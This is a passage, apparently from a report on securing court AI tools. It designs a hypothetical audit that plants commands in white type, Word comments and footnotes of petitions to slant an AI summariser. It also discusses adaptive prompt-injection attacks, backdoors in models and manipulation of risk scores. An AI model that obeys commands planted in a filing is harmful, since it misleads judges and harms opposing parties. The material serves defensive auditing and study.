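| Register | Each tool's purpose and risk class in Sinapses, the national register | Exposure to attack and history of attack tests |
| Logs | Automatic for high-risk tools where possible; labels on AI output | Links between each answer, its source passage, the model version and the user |
| Audits | Regular for high-risk tools | Attack tests in proportion to risk |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Evidence that allows a controlled rerun |
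| Hidden text | No specific rule | Separation, preservation and a certificate in the case file |
| New contracts | Legal, data-protection and security terms | Minimum defences against attack, logs and an incident plan |

A court could ignore the right-hand column without breaking the resolution, because the note only makes proposals to the courts and leaves binding rules for later. It also groups the safeguards into three levels of maturity. The first covers logs and human supervision, the second covers safe document handling, and the third covers red-team tests and periodic attack audits. A court could therefore spend years on the first two levels without finding out whether its defences work. The council chose this order because it fears that courts forced to do everything at once would respond with paperwork.

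The larger programme is PROSEG-IA, a proposed adversarial security programme for AI in the Brazilian judiciary. It would include a national survey of weaknesses, a protocol for attack audits, purchasing rules, requirements for shared platforms, training, an incident protocol and talks with the legal profession. The council endorsed it as a framework and recommended starting with language models that process outside documents. This partly corrects the risk classes, since a summarising tool classed as low-risk could be among the first systems covered.

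Individual courts would adapt their tools and contracts, the national committee would develop the protocols, and the council's technology department would provide technical support. The more complex work, including attack audits, could go to Justiça [+Segura], a cybersecurity project that the council runs with the United Nations Development Programme. Existing contracts would change gradually so that essential services do not stop.

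### Why detection is not enough

Regional measures, such as the Minas Gerais note on bad-faith litigation, have focused on misconduct. Such rules may deter lawyers, but they can be used only after someone has found the text.

Ludvigsen and colleagues give a broader reason for not relying on detection. Security engineers assume that no defence is perfect, so a resilient system must also tolerate an attack and recover from it. For automated legal systems, they recommend backup systems or people who can take over, and ways to undo the effects of a failure. They also warn against relying only on technical measures.

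The Brazilian note accepts part of this argument. It describes both output filters and human review as necessary but insufficient. Review can become a formality when staff handle many cases without logs or sources to check. The note says much less about recovery. Saving the evidence allows a court to establish that a summary was slanted, but the note does not explain how the court should find other cases affected by the same fault, or how it should keep working if it has to switch the tool off.

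### Guidance in Connecticut and in England and Wales

Other courts ask for less. Connecticut's AI rule covers only checking a tool's output. In England and Wales, guidance for judges from October 2025 warns about hidden white text and reminds them that they are personally responsible for material issued in their name. Both are policies for users, and neither requires testing a tool against attacks. They may be adequate for a judge who reads every filing in full, but a judge who uses a summary to avoid reading 300 pages is unlikely to notice what the summary left out.

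### Whether EU law now covers computational law

In 2022 Ludvigsen and colleagues argued that EU law did not explicitly regulate computational law, their term for automated legal reasoning and decisions, or its cybersecurity. The existing rules were scattered across product guidance, national measures and voluntary coordination. They wrote that these systems would remain in a grey area until more binding law specified which techniques to use. They had hopes for the AI Act, then still a proposal.

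The claim is now too strong as a description of the law on paper. The Act lists judicial assistance as a high-risk use, and Article 15 explicitly mentions poisoning and adversarial examples. Even in 2022 the claim needed some qualification, because the proposal already mentioned both attacks. Ludvigsen and colleagues quoted Article 15's general duty and its paragraph on errors, but not its paragraph on attacks.

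Their prediction that most computational law would be high-risk also now looks wrong. The Commission's draft excludes lawyers' tools from that category, along with many of the tools courts use for searching, sorting and organising. The complaint that no EU rule addresses the particular dangers of a law firm's document-review software still seems largely right.

They were more accurate about enforcement. They worried that enforcement would depend on providers reporting their own failures, and that injustice could go undetected for a long time. They would have preferred a review before such systems went into use, and expected private notified bodies to do the technical testing. The Act does require an assessment before use, but it lets providers of justice tools and risk scores do it themselves, so the outside check is weaker than they expected.

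It also remains unclear which techniques to use. Article 15 asks only for "appropriate" measures, the standard meant to give the details was still a draft at its public enquiry, and the duties do not begin until December 2027. Brazil's note is far more explicit about the security of court software and covers details as small as the colour of the type, but Brazilian courts are free to disregard it.

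## How to design a security audit of a predictive legal tool

The binding rules in Brazil and the EU leave courts, vendors and auditors to decide which attacks to try on a tool and how many failures to accept. They can borrow much of the method from other fields. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adapts the planning, fieldwork and reporting phases of ordinary information-systems audits to machine learning, and describes a pilot at two organisations. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free advice on software security, covers the fieldwork in more detail in its guide *AI security testing*. Testers define the scope, learn how the system works, list the threats, write attack scenarios, run them, assess the damage, arrange repairs and test again.

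### A claim that a test could disprove

A test produces an observation, such as 12 wrong summaries out of 300. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an auditor also has to judge whether the observations support a particular claim. The claim must identify the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the result that counts as a pass. The paper sets out 44 requirements for such audits, drawn from 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, who supported nearly all of them. However, only about 8% of the people invited to the survey replied, and nobody has yet measured whether the requirements improve a real audit.

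A hypothetical court uses a software assistant to give the judge a one-page summary of each new petition, with fixed fields for facts, requests, disputed points and deadlines. The court claims that a party who can file documents, but has no other access to its computers, cannot make the summary omit or misstate material information in more than 1% of petitions. Information is material if a lawyer would expect it to affect what the judge does.

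The scope has to include the programs that convert files to text and search earlier filings, because a fault in either would spoil the summary. The vendor probably rents its language model from another company. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement about such outside components after two survey respondents raised the problem. Auditors should list these components and explain how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion. If the model's maker can update it without telling the court, the audit could be out of date within a day.

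The threat model describes a lawyer who wants an urgent order. She knows that the court uses an assistant and can file as many documents as she likes. She never sees the summaries, but she can practise on a similar product. OWASP advises testers to work as hard as the relevant attacker would. In its example, testers examine a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. They train their own copy and attack it, because a plausible attacker would have machine-learning skills and a few days to spare. A law firm with a valuable case could easily pay for the same work.

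### What each level of access can reveal

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access to a tool's code and training data as outside-the-box access, though many auditors count it as part of white-box access. The distinction is useful because a vendor may grant one kind of access and refuse the other.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could reveal about the court's assistant |
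|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Petitions in, summaries out | Attacks that an ordinary litigant could carry out |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, extracted text, sometimes word probabilities | Whether planted text reached the model |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Damaging wording that trial and error would probably miss |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results | Conversion faults, doubtful data, weaknesses the vendor already knows about |

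A court that rents an assistant usually has grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that an organisation deploying someone else's model typically holds the logs, prompts and document stores, but not the weights or training data. Outside regulators often see only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced systems.

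Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it shows how the system actually behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, because there are too many possible inputs to test and auditors can miss rare failures such as backdoors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that even partial access to a model's internal states can expose weaknesses that black-box sampling misses.

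Both arguments apply to OxRec. Its formula was public, so black-box access was enough to expose the swap. If the formula had been secret, an auditor would have had to read the code. Full access can also miss problems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, so an auditor of the court's assistant should also ask judges and clerks what has gone wrong.

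Vendors worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they want on a model that they cannot copy. For the court's assistant, the most useful extra access is to the plain text that the conversion program passes to the model. This text is much less sensitive than the model, and it shows whether a hidden command reached the model.

The auditor also needs to know that the court uses the version she tested. Software can behave differently under test than in use, as it did in the Volkswagen cars at the center of the 2015 emissions scandal. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that an approved model produced a given result from approved data, without revealing the model or the data. The paper develops the method for financial risk models. Such a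 proof would expose a substituted model, but it would not detect a weakness in the approved model.

### Petitions, routes and altered copies

The auditor collects 400 petitions from closed cases. They cover the court's usual subjects and lengths, and some were written by people without lawyers. She uses 100 to develop attacks and keeps 300 for the test. She prefers unpublished petitions because the model is less likely to have seen them in training. She also removes near-copies, because if 200 of the 300 came from one firm's template, the test would mostly measure how the assistant handles that template.

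A lawyer then lists the material points in each petition before anyone runs the software. Without this list, reviewers could read a well-written summary and conclude that a missing point was unimportant.

The auditor makes one altered copy of each petition without changing its legal content. She divides five kinds of alteration equally among the 300:

- a command in white type
- a command in a comment attached to the file
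- a command in ordinary type in a footnote
- synonyms and typing errors
- pages of irrelevant but harmless text before an important deadline

Files reach the assistant in four ways. Lawyers upload PDFs to the filing portal, clerks scan paper, clerks upload Word files that arrive by email, and the assistant searches earlier filings in the same case. The auditor sends the clean and altered copies of every petition through all four. OWASP recommends using the real route, with the filters on and everyday settings, because pasting text straight into the model would bypass programs that might remove or damage the text. OWASP also treats an untested route as a finding.

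For each altered copy, the auditor checks whether the planted text reached the model. If the conversion program removed that text, a correct summary is not evidence that the model can resist it, and the court would lose this protection if somebody replaced the program.

### Ordinary variation

Language models can give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models of the time 500 questions based on real cases, each about which of two parties should win. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked again, even at the setting that should make them most consistent. An auditor who compared a model's answer to one clean summary with its answer to one altered summary could easily mistake this variation for a successful attack.

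On each route, the auditor therefore runs every clean petition twice and its altered copy once. Two lawyers check the summaries against the list of material points without knowing which copy each summary came from, and a third settles disagreements. If an altered run differs materially from the first clean run, she runs each copy ten more times. She confirms a failure if the number of these additional runs containing the error is at least five higher for the altered copy than for the clean one.

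The invented results for 300 petitions on each route are as follows.

| Route | Second clean run differed materially | Altered run differed materially | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF through the portal | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| Paper scanned by a clerk | 24 | 26 | 3 |
| Word file uploaded by a clerk | 11 | 47 | 36 |
| Earlier filing found by search | 14 | 20 | 6 |

Results for scanned petitions varied most even without an attack, perhaps because the scanner misread some dates in one run and not in another. The court should address this variation whether or not anyone attacks the tool. Word files had by far the most confirmed failures, and 33 of the 36 came from commands in comments. The conversion program removed comments from PDFs, but nobody had set it to do the same for Word files.

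The other three Word failures were petitions with a command in ordinary type. These three failed on every route, so the four routes together do not provide 1,200 independent trials.

This design needs 3,600 summaries before any reruns. Reading them at five minutes each would take one lawyer 300 hours. A program could compare dates, amounts and requests first, so that lawyers read only the summaries that differ and a random sample of the rest. The design would also miss most attacks that work only one time in ten, because each altered copy gets only one initial run. The auditor could add runs for the alterations that would do the most harm.

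### Repair, retest and the 1% bound

The auditor and the court should agree on the pass criteria before anyone sees the results. Here, each route passes if the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than 1%. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish compliance tests, which check a tool against its own specification, from custom tests, which auditors design when the specification may have missed something. For example, if this vendor's specification covered only hidden text in PDFs, the assistant could pass every compliance test and still follow an instruction in a Word comment.

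The vendor now removes comments from Word files. It also adds a program that finds deadlines and requests in the petition and alerts a clerk if the summary omits one. The auditor retests with 300 new petitions and newly worded commands, since the vendor may have fitted the repair to the old ones. The retest also includes clean petitions to check for false alerts. If the new program raises an alert for one harmless petition in five, clerks will soon dismiss the alerts.

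Suppose that nothing fails on the portal route in the retest. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

When no trials fail, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials. The route narrowly passes, since a single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. Each of the five kinds of alteration appeared in only 60 petitions, so the bound for any one of them is about 5%.

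The audit result also expires. Benbouzid and colleagues ask auditors to specify when the next audit is due, either on a fixed date or after an event such as using the system in a new setting. For this court, the events should include a new model version, a new file format and a newly published attack.

### An attacker who adapts

The 1% bound applies to petitions and alterations like those in the test, but an attacker can choose different ones. Suppose there are 1,000 possible wordings of a hidden command, of which five always work and 995 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, which is within the bound. A tester who tries 300 at random has about a 17% chance of missing all five. But a lawyer who finds one of the five by practising on a similar product will succeed every time she uses it.

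Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested software agents running on a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks against that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a court's own system.

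Repeated attempts also help attackers. In another of the centre's experiments, making 25 attempts at each of five tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each doctored petition had an independent 1% chance of working, a firm that filed 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. CAISI reports that a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models produced at least one successful attack on every model.

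An audit should include a separate exercise in which two security specialists and a litigator spend, say, two weeks trying to defeat the assistant. They can see its summaries and change their approach after each failure. The auditor should record whether the team found a working attack, how long it took and what they needed to know. If the team finds nothing, the auditor cannot use that result to estimate how often attacks would succeed, because the team did not choose its attempts at random.

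### A shorter test for a risk score

Auditing a risk score takes much less work, because the same answers always produce the same score. The auditor takes the files of 1,000 people the service has already assessed, changes one field in each, recalculates the score and counts how many people move to another band. She does this in the service's own software, which also lets her check known answers.

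This invented example borrows the bands and the published drug-misuse weight from OxRec's general score, so recording drug misuse multiplies the estimated rate of reoffending by about 1.77. If a person's probability is r with drug misuse recorded and r′ without it, then

1 − r′ = (1 − r)^(1/1.77).

If a man with a score of 41% hid his drug use, his score would fall to about 26%, which would move him from medium to low. The same lie would move any drug user with a score from 30% to about 47% from medium to low, and any with a score between 50% and about 71% from high to medium.

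Suppose 310 of the 1,000 people have drug misuse on file, and 124 of them have scores in those ranges. One false answer could then lower the band of 12.4% of everyone assessed, or 40% of those with drug misuse on file. The auditor repeats the count for each answer that comes from an interview. She also changes answers to raise the band, as a hostile officer might, and adds a conviction that belongs to someone else.

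This test uses real files, so it counts people, whereas the Dutch inspectors counted possible combinations of answers. The count measures how much the results depend on an answer that nobody has verified. A change of band is not necessarily a mistake, since drug misuse should affect the score. A reasonable rule might be to require the officer to have a document or a second source for any answer that can move more than 5% of people to another band.

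### Flaws that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant flaws that no efficient test will find. In some cases, this holds even when the tester can see the whole model and its training data.

To address this problem, the auditor can check the model's provenance by looking for records of who trained it, with which data, code and random starting values, and who could change them. Good records can rule out some opportunities for tampering, which no number of clean test results can do. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure honestly. This is easier when a vendor supplies only computing power than when the court also depends on the vendor's expertise.

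Developers can also digitally sign each training record together with its label. Changing either one later would invalidate the signature, but an error made before signing would still pass verification.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If such an attacker succeeds, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the rule that triggers the flaw, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. However, the defender first needs examples that trigger the flaw, and Kaneko does not show how to discover that a flaw exists. The proof is somewhat reassuring about a clerk who mislabels records, but it does not cover a vendor that controls the whole training process.

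### Whether the model itself must be robust

After a failed test, a court could either demand a model that resists the attack or change the system around the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations should change the system first. Robust models, such as those given adversarial training, can require over 100 times as much computing to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

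Their argument includes a calculation in which A is the accuracy of a normal model and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model is no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model makes fewer errors only if it gives up less than A × p in accuracy. With A at 95% and p at 1%, it must be more than 94.05% accurate, even before counting the cost of training.

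The result depends heavily on how much harm an error does. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model is preferable under the same equation down to an accuracy of about 86.3%. In court, much of that harm falls on the other party, so an agency that counts only harm to itself will underestimate the value of robustness.

Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company but attacks on inputs realistic. They recommend limiting when a tool makes predictions, adding handwritten rules, and having experts check a random sample of its outputs. They also ask whether an attacker has an easier way to get the same result. For example, an intruder who can edit a criminal record has little reason to design a subtle attack on the risk score.

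Despite its title, the paper makes exceptions for some organisations, including governments and their suppliers, which it says should assess their models and improve the robustness of the riskiest ones. One of these exceptions therefore covers a public court.

For the court's assistant, both sides would probably agree that Word comments should be removed before the model reads the file, which is cheaper and more reliable than training the model to ignore them. A command in ordinary type is harder to handle, because the court cannot delete a sentence that a party has filed. The program that looks for missing deadlines helps, but it would not flag a summary that includes every deadline but describes a weak argument as settled law. Preventing that would require either a model that does not follow the command or a person who reads the petition.

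Random checks by experts also have limits. They can show that attacks are not common, but when only a few important attacks succeed, the checks will usually miss them all. Suppose the court receives 10,000 petitions a year and has a lawyer summarise one in 50 without the assistant. If 20 attacks succeed that year, the sample has only about a 33% chance of including any of them.

The evidence also does not show that a court can simply buy a robust model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to half the time when attackers adapted. Adversarial training was also brittle when its examples covered too few kinds of attack. Neither approach is reliable alone, so the court should probably restrict what it uses the summary for. For example, a judge could use it to navigate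 a long file but read the petition itself before granting an urgent order.

For the risk score, Raff and colleagues have the stronger case. If the formula ignored drug use, lies about it could not change the score, but the score would probably be less accurate. Checking the answer against a medical record or a test solves more of the problem.

### Testing the judge's review

Judges are a safeguard against a tool's errors only if they notice the errors that matter. Vendors often point out that a judge makes the final decision, but Dutch probation officers used OxRec for years without noticing that its scores were wrong.

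OWASP advises testing human oversight like any other defence, including under false urgency, confusion and approval fatigue, in which people who approve many outputs stop examining them. The auditor could ask 20 judges to work through 15 closed cases each, using a summary of each case. Three of each judge's summaries would contain a planted error, such as a missing deadline, an invented concession or a slanted description of the evidence. The judges would know that some summaries might be wrong, but not how many. Because the cases are closed, no litigant would be harmed if a judge missed an error.

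Suppose the judges catch 33 of the 60 planted errors, or 55%. They might catch nearly every invented concession, because it looks odd, but almost no missing deadlines, because nothing on the summary page suggests that one is missing. An attacker would then choose to omit a deadline, so the auditor should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately. The auditor should also compare results from the first five cases with those from the last five, and count how often judges wrongly reject a correct summary.

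Other judges should decide the same cases, some with correct summaries and some with no summary. If the judges with slanted summaries reach different decisions, the summaries are influencing them even when they say they checked the petition. The auditor can also test whether judges catch more errors if they read the petition and note their own view before seeing the summary. Working in that order would lose much of the time the assistant saves, so the court would have to decide whether it was still worth using.

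The warning about the test should make the judges more alert than usual, so 55% is probably too high for an ordinary working day. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested how well language models judge the ordinary meaning of legal words, warns judges against taking such a system at face value when it is wrong a fifth of the time. But a judge with 40 petitions to read in a morning may have little choice but to rely on it.

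## How audit findings are reported and who may see them

A judge or defence lawyer can rely on an audit only if the report includes enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests or find fault with them. The same details may help an attacker or a competitor, so vendors and courts often want to keep them private.

### A specimen finding

In the hypothetical audit of the court's assistant, most failures came from commands in Word comments. The auditor might report that finding as follows.

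| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Summariser 3.2 with Word converter 1.8; rented language model, January version |
| Dates | Test 2–20 March; retest 13–17 April |
| Attacker assumed | A lawyer who can file documents but never sees the summaries |
| Access granted | Summaries, logs and extracted text; no access to model weights or training data |
| Test | 60 closed petitions, each with a command in a Word comment |
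| Result | 33 confirmed failures, or 55% (95% interval: 42% to 67%); none when filed as PDFs |
| Severity | High: the attack takes no special skill, and a missing deadline is hard to notice |
| Repair | Converter 1.9 removes comments and saves them for a clerk to inspect |
| Retest | No failures in 60 new petitions (95% upper bound: about 5%) |
| Not tested | Tracked changes, spreadsheets, text in other languages |
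| Paid for by | The court; the vendor checked a draft for factual errors |

The audit report lists severity on its own line because a rare failure can still do great harm. The auditor should give reasons for the rating, since the court and the vendor may argue for a lower one.

A murder case about DNA software shows why the version and the funder matter. TrueAllele, which estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample, is not a predictive legal tool, but its secrecy raises the same questions. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele cited more than 30 validation studies and publications. His declaration left out that he and current or former employees had taken part in the studies. Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, pointed out that the version used against Pickett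 was newer than every study cited.

After the retest, the auditor can report that she found no failures in 60 petitions with commands in Word comments, but not that the assistant is secure. That claim would also cover tracked changes, which she did not test, and next month's model, which she could not test. She should state these limits in the same sentence as the result, since a vendor will probably quote only one sentence in its brochure.

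### Why a good result may not carry over to court

In *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023) argue that most evaluations of legal AI show little about how well it works in practice. The models they discuss are old, but their objections are to how the tests are designed and apply just as well to newer models.

One objection to an audit's test results is that the test questions may already have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-4 could solve most programming-contest problems published before its training data ended, but not later ones. Auditors should therefore report when the test documents were written and whether they were ever public.

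A related fault, leakage, gives the model information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review that found that most papers claiming to predict judgments had used text from the final judgment, including the verdict. Like a memorised outcome, a verdict left in the text can make a model look more resistant to attack than it is. The report should list every input and when it would become available in a real case.

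Small changes in a prompt can also change the result, and reordering the worked examples alone can change accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues write that outsiders do not know how people use these models in practice, but a court can look at its own logs. Its auditor should take the wording of her test prompts from those logs and print it in the report.

The people in the test may also differ from those the tool will assess. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in many American courts, was built on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was one-tenth of the rate in those data. A security result can also fail to transfer, because the number of people whom one false answer would move to another risk band depends on how many have scores near a boundary. A court that borrows another court's audit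 should at least count how many people in its own files one false answer would move.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe bias audits of two leading hiring tools. The audits were carefully limited to exclude whether the tools worked, yet each vendor could truthfully call its product audited. The "not tested" line in the specimen makes such omissions easier to see.

### What a defendant can check

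Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, partly because COMPAS rated him high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the score was accurate.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and could use other information to argue that the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

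Checking the answers on a risk assessment form would expose a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a fault in the calculation. Every answer on a Dutch defendant's OxRec form could have been correct while the software applied the wrong formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the judge and Loomis had the same copy of the assessment. That is fair in one sense, but it meant neither could detect such a fault.

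The court did limit the use of COMPAS. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and the report to the judge must carry four warnings about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, doubts about its treatment of minorities, and the need to keep monitoring and adjusting such tools. The warnings do not cover manipulation or software errors.

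In Corey Pickett's case, the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to the source code, test records, bug reports and change logs of TrueAllele, a DNA program, under a protective order. Such an order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The judges noted that earlier reviews of two competing programs had found serious faults, and that one of them, used in thousands of prosecutions in New York, had to be withdrawn.

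*Pickett* does not overturn *Loomis*, as the courts belong to different states. The cases also differ in subject. *Pickett* concerned whether expert evidence was reliable enough for a trial, while *Loomis* concerned sentencing, where Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply. A defendant in New Jersey must show a "particularized need" for the code. Judges consider how specific the request is, whether expert testimony supports it, and how the court could protect the company's secrets.

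That requirement can be circular, because a defendant may need to see the code to explain why he needs it. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case in which police had used facial recognition, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the state to identify the tool and explain how officers had used it. The court postponed the question of source code until the record was fuller, partly because Miles did not yet know whether he needed it. The state's association of police chiefs (NJSACOP, 2025) had argued that the software played a minimal role in the investigation and would not be evidence at trial.

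A good audit report could help break the circle. If it records that nobody tested the version used in a case, or that an earlier version miscalculated, the defence has a specific reason to ask for more. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, prefers a simpler solution. Her privacy group, EPIC, filed a brief in *Miles*. She calls the treatment of proprietary information a loophole and points to Idaho, where defendants can see all the documents and data on a pretrial risk tool and nobody can use trade secrecy to block the request.

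### Between secrecy and publication

The access allowed under a protective order can range from generous to nearly useless. TrueAllele's maker first offered to let a defence expert read the code on a computer without storage devices, under video surveillance, while taking notes by hand. A breach would carry an automatic $1 million fine. The program has about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder estimated that reading them all would take eight and a half years.

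The defence proposed that its expert use a separate computer with the necessary software and copy relevant lines into his report, which the court would keep sealed. The expert also wanted to run the code. A security auditor would also need to run it, because reading a program is a poor way to learn how a doctored file affects it. In *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, Zeidman (2026) complains that parties with weak arguments exploit such outdated orders. As an expert witness, he has a professional interest in wider access, but the terms first offered to Pickett support his complaint.

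Trade secrecy does not always prevent disclosure in civil cases either. A federal court in Illinois ordered Amazon to hand over some of the code for its cashierless shops, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Provide ‘Just Walk Out’ Source Code in Privacy Suit* (2026).

Even a generous order can leave other defendants uninformed. Pickett's lawyers offered to use the code only for his defence, so if their expert had found a fault, they might have been unable to warn others the program had implicated. A better order would let the expert report any serious fault to the judge, who could then decide whom to tell.

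A public summary can reveal much more than the *Loomis* warnings without helping attackers. The court could publish the specimen finding but leave out the exact wording of the commands. It could also delay publication until the vendor has repaired the flaw. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for repairs. That delay is reasonable for the public, but someone may be sentenced during it, so the court should stop using the affected function at once or tell the parties in pending cases privately.

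A vendor could also prove some facts about a model without revealing the model itself. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed such proofs on a desktop computer. For a small logistic regression, a proof took about 0.6 seconds to produce and 0.16 seconds to check. At that speed, the Dutch probation service could produce a proof for each of its 43,500 yearly uses of OxRec in a little over seven hours of computing time. The largest model in the experiment had 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than the language models behind legal assistants have.

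The researchers warn that a proof covers the version of the model that the vendor has registered, which may differ from the one running in the office. If every probation report came with its own proof, a lawyer could compare the answers and score in the report with those in the proof, which would largely solve this problem.

### The legal risk to outside testers

Many flaws are found only because outsiders look for them. In the United States, those outsiders may risk violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines two of the Act's rules. The access rule punishes people who obtain information by entering a computer without permission or by exceeding the permission they have. The damage rule punishes people who knowingly send code or commands and intentionally impair a system.

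Some courts read the access rule broadly, so that breaking a website's terms of service could violate it, while others read it narrowly and required the user to have gotten past a technical barrier. The table shows the researchers' conclusions for a paying customer whose contract forbids copying or disrupting the service.

| Attack | Access rule, narrow | Access rule, broad | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
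| Altering an input so that the model errs | No | No | No |
| Copying the model through repeated queries | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning its training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Exploiting flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is more lenient than the 2018 paper on the same statute, which treated altered inputs as an arguable violation. The table does not cover prompt injection. A tester could compare it to an altered input, but a prosecutor could argue that the hidden command made the model do a different task, which would make the damage rule apply.

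Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a police database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even if not for that purpose. It left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract.

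In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the same act, so a tester without permission still takes some risk.

An auditor working for a court should get written permission that names the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack. She needs it from the vendor as well as the court, because the court cannot authorise an attack on someone else's servers. She should test data poisoning on a separate copy of the tool, so that no false record reaches the one in use.

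Good intentions do not excuse testing a tool in a live case. Matthew Elliott called his hidden text an audit, but the judge in Connecticut sanctioned him. His opponent had not agreed to the experiment and could have lost because of it. Similarly, a defendant who gives a probation officer false answers to test a risk score is lying to the officer. A litigant who suspects that a tool is vulnerable can ask the judge for an examination, or try old documents on a similar product if its terms allow that.

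### When a flaw may have affected decided cases

The court's managers and the vendor need to hear about a serious flaw first, so that they can stop further harm. Other courts that use the same product should hear soon afterwards, followed by the judges, parties and lawyers in the affected cases. In criminal cases, the prosecutor and the public defender's office should hear too, because many convicted people no longer have a lawyer.

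A useful notice of a software fault would include the original output, the corrected output and whether the judge saw the original before deciding. A notice that mentions only the fault will not help much. Lesley describes the case of Willie Lynch, whom Florida police identified through facial recognition without telling him that the match had a confidence rating of only one star. An appeal court rejected his complaint because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently.

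To find the people affected by a faulty risk score, the service can recalculate old results from the stored answers. People still in prison whose corrected risk band is lower should be told first.

Tracing a flaw in a language-model assistant requires more records. Suppose the invented court used the faulty Word converter for eight months and summarised 12,000 petitions. Its logs show that 1,500 arrived as Word files, and 90 of those contained comments. Most of the comments are harmless notes between colleagues. The court summarises each of the 90 files several times with and without its comments, and finds that seven summaries consistently change materially. It can then write to the parties in those seven cases. Without the logs, it would have to search all 12,000 files or send everyone a vague warning.

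For every summary, the court needs to keep the kind of records that Brazil's technical note recommends saving after an incident, such as the source file's hash, the output and the model's version. It also needs to keep the case number, the file type, the extracted text and the converter's version. A record of who opened the summary, and when, helps show whether the summary could have influenced a ruling. These records need strong protection because they will contain text from sealed cases.

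In *Miles*, the prosecution produced two lists of possible matches. Miles was eighth on one list, and five different pictures of him filled the first five places on the other. The State Police found no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from. An auditor could not reliably repeat either search without knowing which system, settings and photograph collection it used.

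Even complete logs may not be enough if a court rents its model, because the court can't rerun the petition once the supplier withdraws the old version. A lawyer would then have to compare the saved summary with the petition by hand. The court should therefore ask the supplier to keep old versions available at least until the time for appeals has passed.
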